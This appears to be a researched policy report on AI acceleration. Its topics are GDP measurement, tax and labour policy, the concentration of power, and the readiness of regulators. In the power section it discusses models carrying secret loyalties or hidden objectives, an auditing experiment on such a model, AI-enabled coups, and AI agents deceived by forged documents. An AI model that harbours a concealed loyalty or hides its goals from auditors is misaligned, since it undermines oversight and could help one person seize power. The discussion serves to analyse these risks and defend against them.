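Economic statistics can also miss the gains from cheaper services. If a student replaces a $50 lesson with a $1 AI tutor, spending falls by $49. Statisticians will record a gain only if they recognise the two as the same service at a lower price.

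GDP may be worst at measuring AI's effects inside the frontier developers. National accounts generally value a company's own research at what it costs. If AI made a developer's research ten times as productive for the same money, that part of GDP wouldn't change until the company sold something better. Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring its risks forward, because breaking one link is enough to do great damage. An AI system that is superhuman at software might add only 2% to GDP and still let a criminal attack the financial system. A government that waited for higher growth before treating AI as powerful could therefore respond too late.

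## Which economic policies could cope with fast and uneven growth?

Governments can't know how fast AI will change their economies, so they need policies that work whether that change is fast or slow. Unemployment insurance has the best record, because it can expand in a slump and shrink afterwards. But most rich countries get much of their revenue from taxing work, so if income moves from workers to the owners of machines, revenue could fall just when more people need help. Consumption taxes and public shareholdings could replace the lost revenue, though the case for them rests mostly on theory and on the experience of oil-producing places.

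### How a shift away from wages cuts revenue

The OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries raised, on average, 49% of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions in 2023, and only 12% from corporate income tax, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). In *The future of tax policy*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate that about three quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour.

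Germany's tax figures illustrate how a shift in income from wages to capital could reduce government revenue. Taxes came to 37.3% of GDP in 2023. Personal income tax supplied 26.4% of that revenue, social contributions 38.4% and corporate tax 6.0%. For every €1,000 of GDP, the state therefore collected €242 from income tax and social contributions and €22 from corporate tax. Suppose that wages make up €600 of the €1,000 and capital income the other €400, and that all of the €242 comes from wages. The state then collects about €40 in tax on every €100 of wages, but less than €6 on every €100 of capital income.

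If €100 moves from wages to capital income, the state loses about €35, or 9% of its revenue. The economy would have to grow by about 10% to make up the loss, and total wages would still be lower than before.

The example overstates the loss a little, because some personal income tax already falls on capital income. It could also understate the loss, since Germany might collect little tax on profits that go to American AI companies.

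Total wages can still rise when labour's share of income falls. If output doubled while that share dropped from 60% to 40%, total wages would rise by a third, and so would the tax on them. Tax revenue is most at risk if many people lose work before the economy has grown much. Louise Sheiner of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and her co-authors studied how four AI scenarios would affect the US federal budget, but declined to say how likely each one was.

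### Support for people who lose work

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost wage for a limited time. In the economic policy framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026) calls unemployment insurance the most direct, tested and rapidly scalable help for displaced workers. Studies cited in the framework found that longer benefits did little to discourage job search during the Great Recession and the pandemic, and helped families keep up essential spending. But many American states run their systems on old software, and during the pandemic they took months to deliver emergency extensions and wrongly paid out billions of dollars. Governments could fix these systems now, without waiting to see how AI affects jobs.

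Wage insurance helps people whose new job pays less than their old one. If a worker loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $40,000, the government might pay half the difference, $10,000 a year, for two years. This gives the worker a reason to accept the new job instead of waiting for one that pays as well as the old one. In an American study that Anthropic cites, wage insurance raised employment enough to cover its own cost through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. Results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

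Retraining has a mixed record. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reports uneven results for traditional government programmes, but significant income gains from shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries. Those courses usually screen their applicants, so they might do less for everyone else. The paper also describes an American programme that Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have outlined for workers displaced by automation. It would cost about $700 million a year at first, and more as job losses grew.

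All three policies assume there are jobs to go to. Anthropic accepts that if AI can replace people across most of the economy, retraining and job matching may not restore full employment. Governments might then have to pay people whether or not they work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a universal basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

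Large trials suggest cash doesn't make most people stop working. The nonprofit OpenResearch, which OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that people who got the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, with little effect on employment. Dennis Egger and colleagues found that local prices barely rose when the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya.

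These trials can't show how a permanent national scheme would work. Their participants could still look for jobs, and the payments didn't require a national tax increase. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly a tenth of GDP, while all American taxes together raise about a quarter of GDP.

### What to tax instead of work

In the Brookings working paper *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider two stages. In the first, labor loses much of its value but people still consume most of what the economy makes. Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes during this stage, because shareholders who earn no wages still pay tax when they spend.

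A constant consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Either way, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. Because the rate is the same every year, the tax doesn't reduce the return on saving, as a yearly tax on investment income would. A consumption tax alone takes a larger share of income from poor households, which spend nearly everything they earn. Korinek and Lockwood would combine it with an equal payment to everyone, which makes the combined policy progressive. All OECD countries except the United States already have a value-added tax, the usual form of consumption tax.

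Several proposals aim at AI more directly.

| Tax | Who pays it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Owners of AI chips | Discourages productive investment |
| Token tax on consumers | People who buy AI output for their own use | Misses AI that people run on their own machines |
| Robot tax | Owners of robots | Discourages productive investment |
| Tax on excess profits | Firms that earn more than investors needed | Hard to tell excess profit from a reward for risk |
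| Higher capital gains tax | Investors who sell assets at a profit | Investors can delay it by not selling |

Korinek and Lockwood would tax the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that consumers buy, and exempt those that businesses use. A student would pay the tax on an AI tutor, but a factory that uses AI to plan deliveries would not. Taxing the factory would make it less productive, which would leave less income to tax later. *Token Taxes*, a paper on limiting the economic risks of advanced AI, favours a surcharge at the point of sale because this raises money where people use AI instead of where companies host it, which would help countries like Germany. However, tax authorities would have to audit the token counts.

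Robot and compute taxes might still be useful for influencing what inventors build. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that taxing machines that replace workers could lead inventors to build machines that help workers instead. This would stop working once labour had lost most of its value.

The second stage is much more speculative. AI systems would own most capital and use a growing share of output for their own purposes, which taxes on people's consumption would miss. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a forest, where cutting more today leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. Capital growing at 15% a year would still grow at 11% after a 4% tax.

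### Public ownership

A government could also own part of the companies that gain from AI. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI didn't say where the fund's money would come from. Altman has separately suggested that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

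After ten years of that levy, the fund would own about 22% of each company (1 − 0.975^10). If the companies were together worth $10 trillion and the fund paid out 3% of its value a year, each American would get about $200 a year. If they were worth $100 trillion, each would get about $2,000. The payments would automatically stay small if AI stalled and grow if it transformed the economy. Korinek and Lockwood value this adjustment because nobody knows how fast AI will advance. But a fund that starts after a boom begins will miss much of the gain.

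Alaska and Norway have run such funds for decades. Alaska saves part of its oil income and has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend didn't reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. Norway invests its oil income abroad and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year.

Both governments owned the oil to begin with. A government that wants shares in AI companies has to buy them, tax the companies or take the shares, and companies may move abroad to avoid taxation or seizure. Ownership could also weaken regulation, since voters who receive dividends from AI companies have a reason to oppose safety rules that cut profits. A fund that holds shares in many industries, like Norway's, has less of this problem.

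Anthropic instead proposes personal investment accounts, building on those the US government has begun to open for children at birth. It would extend them to young workers and people in the jobs most exposed to AI, and the accounts might hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic admits that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

### What the AI companies stand to gain

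OpenAI and Anthropic have reasons to shape this debate. Fortune (2026) reported in June that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a public wealth fund could become a large buyer. Promises to share future wealth may also make voters less hostile to the companies now. Goldman (2026), also in Fortune, reported that critics called OpenAI's proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism."

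The companies are often vaguest about what they would have to pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes higher taxes on corporate income and a general shift of taxation from labour to capital (Angelo, 2026), but it describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory." Anthropic's 2025 list recommends faster permits for data centres and power lines in nearly every scenario, but taxes on tokens or computing only in scenarios with measurable wage declines and job losses. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for the most severe scenario in its 2026 framework.

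The companies suggest some policies that are not in their own interest. Anthropic thinks token and compute taxes deserve serious study, though it acknowledges they would reduce its revenue. If unemployment reached about 10%, it would also support government rules to manage how fast firms replace workers, as long as the rules applied to all firms.

### Policies that switch on by themselves

A legislature can decide in advance what to do when an economic indicator passes a set threshold. This suits AI because lawmakers don't have to agree on a forecast. The policy stays off if the disruption never comes, and help starts without months of debate if it comes suddenly. OpenAI's April paper includes safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Anthropic's framework has three levels of response, which begin when unemployment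 reaches about 5%, reaches about 10%, and exceeds any historical peak. Unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published the framework.

The unemployment rate can miss serious damage because it counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. Suppose a workforce of 100 has 95 people in jobs and 5 looking. If AI eliminates six jobs and all six people look for new ones, unemployment rises from 5% to 11%. If they give up looking, it rises to only 5.3% (5 out of 94), and Anthropic's second level never starts. The rate also doesn't change when people keep their jobs but their pay falls. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income as well.

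Extended Benefits, an existing automatic programme in the United States, shows another way to choose a trigger badly. Since 1970, it has lengthened unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Under its basic rule, at least 5% of insured workers must be claiming benefits, and that rate must be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. The second condition makes sense in a recession. But if AI raised unemployment and it stayed high, the rate would no longer be 20% higher than in earlier years, and the extra benefits would end within about two years, even if no jobs had come back. Anthropic also says the programme starts late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

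An indicator can give a false alarm too. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. Unemployment crossed that line in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed.

A false alarm does little harm if it triggers a few months of extra benefits, but much more if it triggers a permanent new tax. Governments should therefore use fast indicators for temporary payments and base lasting changes on slower ones, such as a decline in labour's share of income over several years. Even such a decline could have causes other than AI.

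### If states stop needing their citizens

All these policies depend on governments wanting to support people who no longer work. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, questions whether they will. Some governments that are funded by oil do little for their people, because the money arrives whether or not citizens are healthy, educated or productive. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale. States and companies now invest in people partly because they need people's work and taxes, and they would lose that reason if machines supplied both.

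They propose three kinds of remedy. The first is technology, such as wastewater monitoring for new diseases, that prevents AI-enabled disasters, so that a frightened public doesn't hand control of AI to a few people. The second is spreading AI widely through tools that make people more productive and models that small firms can run and adapt themselves. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. The third is stronger democracy, including campaign finance reform and faster courts. Governments should also prepare a wealth fund that must pay citizens a fixed share, or constitutional duties to meet basic needs.

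The strongest evidence against the argument is that democracies already spend heavily on people who don't work. Pensioners receive generous support because they vote, and because younger people expect to grow old. Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, used the oil money to benefit its citizens. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined long historical records in 2011 and found that oil and minerals generally didn't make countries more authoritarian. These examples are less reassuring about AI, though, because pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norwegians still pay taxes on their wages.

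These remedies have problems. Spreading powerful AI could help criminals before the defences are ready. Drago and Laine concede that tools to help workers won't keep people competitive forever and may mostly benefit the most talented. They also expected this period to last at least a few years, partly because METR's early trend implied that it would take almost seven years for AI to be able to complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time. Others have since reported that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, which would shorten that to about four years. Their institutional proposals are therefore more important than they first appeared, and a fund or a legal right is easier to win while workers can still go on strike.

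### The case for waiting

Taxing AI early could slow the growth that governments hope to share. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that such a tax would raise the cost of useful computing and make American companies less competitive. It quotes Korinek and Lockwood's own comparison of the tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. A tax could also discourage hospitals and small businesses from using AI that would benefit them.

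The damage that would justify new taxes is also hard to find so far. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market as a whole, although Amodei had warned of lasting job losses a month earlier. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel rejects the idea that capital gains at labour's expense and points out that new technology can also make workers more valuable.

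However, an article in IPS Journal argues that governments will design better taxes now than in the middle of a crisis. Amodei thinks that even governments' early steps are at least a year behind AI's progress. But governments can design a tax now and collect it later. The case for waiting is strong for compute and robot taxes, which discourage investment from the first day, but weak for repairing unemployment systems, collecting better data and writing good triggers, which cost little and would help in an ordinary recession.

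A public fund is harder to judge, because it has to start early to be worth much and governments have to find the money for it. They could begin with a small, diversified fund. If AI fell short of expectations, they would still own shares in other industries.

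## Could the acceleration give one company or government too much power?

A lead of a few months in AI matters little at today's pace. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead could give one company or government an advantage that nobody else could check. AI could also concentrate power without such an acceleration, because a ruler or executive who replaces staff with obedient AI systems needs fewer people to cooperate. The 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed most often raised concerns about concentrated power and rapid progress behind closed doors. Nobody has yet seized power in this way, so these concerns rest on reasoning and history.

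### Why a fixed lead is worth more when progress is faster

Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and automates its research first. Its models help build better ones, and it keeps the strongest for its own staff, either because they speed up research or because they seem too dangerous to sell. It could then use them to beat competitors, break into computer systems, persuade officials or design weapons, while everyone else has weaker models.

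Chan and colleagues calculate that at ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. The table shows how that pace would affect a four-month lead. For simplicity, each company's pace jumps tenfold as soon as it reaches a certain level, and the follower gets there four months after the leader. The figures are months of progress at today's pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
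|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 44 | 4 | 40 |
| 6 | 64 | 24 | 40 |

The follower stays four months behind the leader, but those four months now contain more than three years of progress at the old pace. The gap in progress stops growing once the follower speeds up too, and it would shrink if progress later slowed for both. If the pace only doubled, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, a four-month lead would equal eight months at the old pace, which is useful but hardly decisive.

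The leader could also get further ahead in calendar time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggest that it might buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. They cite Davidson's personal judgement that there is a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. That is about the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

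A company that uses a model for four months before releasing it also has a four-month lead over the public, including its customers and regulators, even if its rivals have equally capable models. IFP warns that this gap could give a company great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion, though it calls these risks speculative.

A few people inside a company can also gain a lead over their colleagues. Today many researchers need access to the newest model to do their jobs. If AI systems did those jobs, a few executives might be the only people with full access. They could decide how much computing power to spend on their own projects, and few others would know how capable the model was.

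### When leaders need fewer people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations had made it a national scandal. An AI system built only to obey would have dismissed the prosecutor at once.

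Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, few of them in mature democracies, where soldiers have usually stayed loyal to the constitution. They fear that AI could remove this protection in two ways. A leader could openly demand AI systems that obey him above all others. Or someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve an institution while working for one person. Both dangers depend on AI systems far more capable than today's, and on governments and armies giving them important work.

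AI could change the civil service sooner. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that Americans learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. An AI system designed to keep secrets wouldn't speak up. It could also act too quickly for a court to prevent the damage. If it acted online, its victims might not be able to tell that the government was responsible.

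Much of this risk doesn't depend on superintelligence. In a lecture published by the research institute LawAI, Rozenshtein argues that presidents could expand their power with today's tools and the legal authority they already have. Many governments don't fully use their powers because they lack staff. A tax authority that can investigate only a few thousand people a year has to choose its cases carefully. With cheap AI labour it could investigate every critic of the government, and each investigation might be legal on its own.

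But slow and reluctant officials also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter don't oppose AI in government, and some of them want it to do a great deal. The difficulty is removing pointless delay while keeping the delay that gives people time to object.

### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the laws that bind people. If an official told such an agent to search an opponent's private messages without a warrant, it would refuse, as a conscientious human official would. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that the agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that before giving agents any official power, governments should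 verify that they obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

This would work best against flagrant abuses, such as an order to ignore a court ruling. Unclear cases are harder. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires, and the agent would have to decide whom to believe. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems often have less information about a situation than a person would, which makes them easier to deceive. For example, an official could show the agent a forged warrant.

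Law-following AI is worth having, but it is no substitute for institutions that can resist abuses of power. Some dangerous acts may be legal, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, and developers would have to forbid those separately. A ruler with a compliant legislature could also change the law. And an agent that refused too many legitimate requests would give officials a good excuse to remove its restrictions.

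### Giving courts, legislatures and citizens comparable tools

Those institutions will struggle if only the executive has strong AI. A president can adopt a new system with one decision, but members of Congress must first agree with one another. O'Keefe and colleagues pose open research questions about whether the government's AI systems could automatically report abuses to Congress or comply with court orders, and which tools would help judges keep up. Chan and colleagues also want citizens and civil society groups to get timely access to AI that can detect, document and contest unlawful uses.

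Suppose an agency uses AI to cancel 50,000 people's benefits overnight. At two hours per case, lawyers would need 100,000 hours to handle them all, which is about a year's work for 55 lawyers. An AI tool might find the same legal error in 30,000 of the decisions within a day, and the lawyers could then ask a judge to suspend all 30,000 at once. The judge would still need time to consider the request, so a rule that mass decisions take effect only after several weeks might help as much as the tool.

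Giving everyone every capability would be dangerous, however. Davidson and colleagues recommend different access for different abilities.

| Ability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public, where this is safe | No small group can then out-plan everyone else |
| Finding security flaws | First the defenders of critical systems, then more people | Defenders can fix the flaws before attackers find them |
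| AI research | Employees on several teams, and outside auditors | They could notice a secret loyalty |
| Weapons development | Only projects that several government bodies oversee | Wide access would help terrorists, but secrecy would help a coup |

The middle rows are the hardest to put into practice, because the same model may be good at both office work and hacking. A company that restricts the whole model for security reasons also keeps the public from using it for planning.

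### Preventing secret loyalties and sharing control

Auditors have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty if they can see how the company made the model. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, several teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. This is a good reason to place auditors inside companies, although a more advanced model might hide a secret loyalty better than this one hid its objective.

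Companies can also make such a loyalty harder to create. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing the work among separate teams and having several people review all the code that goes into a model. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that others could tell if someone had altered it. These measures must work against the chief executive as well as outside hackers. They will offer little protection if reviewers approve AI-written code without reading it.

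A company could prevent any one person from controlling its powerful internal models alone. A large computing job might need approval from several people, and outside auditors could read the logs. An independent board could oversee the company's leaders, and employees could keep a say in decisions even after AI systems could do their jobs. Contracts could give the company and the government each a veto over especially dangerous uses. Armies could buy AI from several independent suppliers and make sure no single person commands enough of it to overthrow the government.

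All of this takes time, and detailed logs could later become evidence against the company in a lawsuit. Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could abolish many of the safeguards. But they argue that some, such as contract terms, can't be changed without the other side's consent, and that other powerful people might together be strong enough to preserve the rest. They also think many leaders would seize power only if it were easy. This is a guess about human behaviour, but even a safeguard that only delays a leader gives others time to react.

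### Would rivals and slow factories prevent it?

Competition is the best reason to doubt that one company could gain so much power. Epoch AI's records of the most expensive models include more than twenty developers since 2020, compared with four between 2000 and 2020. Catching up also gets cheaper, because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. A model that costs $900 million in computing today would cost about $300 million next year and $100 million the year after.

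The cost of training a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, so fewer companies may be able to afford to train one. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had achieved the top score on a demanding science benchmark. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to shrink, though they acknowledge reasons it might grow.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more protection. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. At today's pace, a gap that small limits what a closed developer can do with its lead. At ten times the pace, four months would again bring more than three years of progress at today's rate. The real gap is probably larger than four months, since such comparisons usually leave out models that companies haven't released.

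If AI progress sped up tenfold, rivals would have to stay within weeks of each other to keep each other in check. Even a two-week gap would equal about five months of progress at today's pace. IFP wants to extend America's lead with tighter chip controls and measures against copying American models' abilities. These policies could give the country more time to manage the risks, but they would also slow some of the rivals that are supposed to keep the leader in check, making such a small gap less likely.

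Competition between companies also does little to restrain a government that can give orders to all of them.

Slow physical industry is a stronger obstacle, but it protects a state from a company much better than it protects citizens from their own government. A company that designed a new weapon in a week would still need materials, factories and tests. People would probably notice, and governments could intervene before the company had an army. Chan and colleagues add that defence may benefit more than attack in some fields, and that AI could become superhuman in a few subjects long before it does so generally. However, hacking and persuasion need no new factories, and a head of state already has an army.

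### Powers that governments could abuse

Governments may need new powers to restrain AI companies, but the people who hold those powers could use them for their own ends. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. Suppose every large training run needs a licence, and an official approves a friendly company's application within a week but leaves its rivals waiting for four months. If research is moving at ten times today's pace, the rivals could lose more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace. The official could describe each delay as caution and would not have to refuse any application.

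A single national AI project would increase this danger. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for one modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a project might have better security and face less pressure to race. But Davidson and colleagues point out that no outside body would know enough to audit it, and that the government and army would depend on one supplier. They recommend centralising development only if other risks make it necessary, and then having legislative committees and courts oversee the project.

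The danger that officials could abuse their power is a stronger reason to limit their discretion than to leave companies unregulated, since an unregulated leading company could also become too powerful. A law could set the same published thresholds for every company, require a decision within a fixed number of days, and make officials give written reasons that a court can review quickly. Reporting requirements are safer than a power to stop research, because an official can't use a report directly to hold a company back. The official could still leak it to a favoured rival or hide it from the legislature. Davidson and colleagues would therefore share such information with legislators from all the major parties as well as with the executive.

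## Which institutions could respond, and could they act in time?

As of December 2026, no public body has all the legal power, technical staff, information and speed it would need to respond to a sudden acceleration in AI. The EU can fine developers, but it took more than five years to gain that power. Britain has a strong technical team that can't compel a company to do anything, and its American equivalent has little money and no permanent head. Governments have acted within days in financial crises and within weeks in a pandemic, but mostly with powers that legislatures had granted years earlier.

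### How far AI advances before a law takes effect

A response can take a long time to start even after politicians have agreed on it. Illinois' governor signed SB 315, which requires yearly audits of large frontier developers, in July 2026, but the audits don't begin until 2028, about 18 months later. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, a time horizon of 16 hours would grow more than 22-fold in those 18 months, to about nine working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would grow about sixfold, to a little over two working weeks.

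The table applies the same arithmetic to other measures.

| Measure | Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from signature to effect | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| White House accord, from signature to the deadline for hiring auditors | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from signature to effect | 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
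| Illinois' SB 315, from signature to first audits | 18 months | 22.6-fold | 6-fold |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force to its main high-risk duties | 40 months | about 1,000-fold | about 50-fold |

These figures measure capability, mostly on software tasks, not harm. A 22 times longer time horizon doesn't imply 22 times as much damage, because damage also depends on who can use the model, what it has permission to do and how well its targets defend themselves. One doubling that let a model complete a cyberattack that earlier models never finished could matter more than several that only improved its bookkeeping. The figures do show how out of date the facts behind a rule may be by the time the rule applies.

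Some of the delay is useful because Illinois needs enough qualified auditors. SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires companies to write and publish documents, which they can do in three months.

The EU took more than five years to go from proposing the AI Act to being able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, had no rules for these models. Negotiators added some and reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

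The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on the same day. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in July. The law also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. One reason for the delays was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The first postponement alone lasts 16 months, or four doublings at the recent rate.

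### Who could act in the United States

The next table rates the main institutions by whether they can judge the technology, learn what a company hasn't published, make the company act, and do all this quickly.

| Body | Legal power over developers | Technical staff | Access to information | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | None | Few | Voluntary | Fast tests, but it has stopped publishing results |
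| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own | Borrowed from agencies | Talks with companies | First report due after 120 days |
| Federal Trade Commission | Can investigate and sue | Mostly lawyers and economists | Strong once it opens a case | Often years |
| US Congress | Can create almost any power | Few | Can issue subpoenas | Usually years, sometimes days |
| EU AI Office | Can seek fines and withdrawals | More than 125 staff in 2025, with many other duties | Can demand documents and test models | Untested |
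| UK AI Security Institute | None | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary, including unreleased models | Weeks for a test |
| Chinese regulators | Broad | Hard to judge from outside | Filings before public launch | Months for a new rule |
| UN scientific panel | None | 40 outside experts | Mostly published research | Yearly reports |

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called CAISSI. The Associated Press investigated it in November for a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April, his successor lasted a few months, and the head of its parent institute now fills in. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

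Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could soften findings that the AI industry dislikes, while others think it could bring the centre attention and money. Some of the centre's work continues. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

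IFP wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. That funding would roughly match the budget of its British counterpart, and is about what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest every hour in 2026. IFP thinks the centre's autonomy matters more than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. This reporting line resembles the arrangement critics dislike, so a law that also protected the centre's right to publish would make it safer. The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

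The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. In August it finished a framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't judge what the tests covered. On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At the recent rate, the time horizon would double about once in that period.

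The group's reported charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). RedState, a conservative news site, reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the group has also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

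On 3 December the group met the companies that had signed the September accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board-level review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates are much earlier than Illinois'. But the AP noted that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The administration also can't penalise a company that misses a date.

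The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the legal power to demand documents and sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which could include breaking a published safety promise. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and its cases start after something has gone wrong. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force. The Justice Department set up its own task force, which focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters (Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

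Congress could give these agencies the powers they lack. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by mid-September Congress had almost no chance of doing so before the midterm elections. Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take over some of their work.

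WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* notes that President Trump has also resisted anything that might hold the industry back. To override his veto with every member voting, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. That isn't impossible, because both parties have members who support binding rules for frontier models (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act, for example, has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. Lau and colleagues expect that the states may move faster.

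### Who could act elsewhere

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position of any regulator outside China. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. As a last resort it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company may still delay by disputing a request in court, and the office learns much less about models that developers have not released. Its staff must also cover other duties, from research funding to advice for small firms.

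The UK AI Security Institute tests unreleased models but can't force companies to give it access. Companies cooperate because its findings are useful to them and a refusal would look bad. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a broad AI law and a single regulator, but the government's AI update that month listed no bill on frontier AI.

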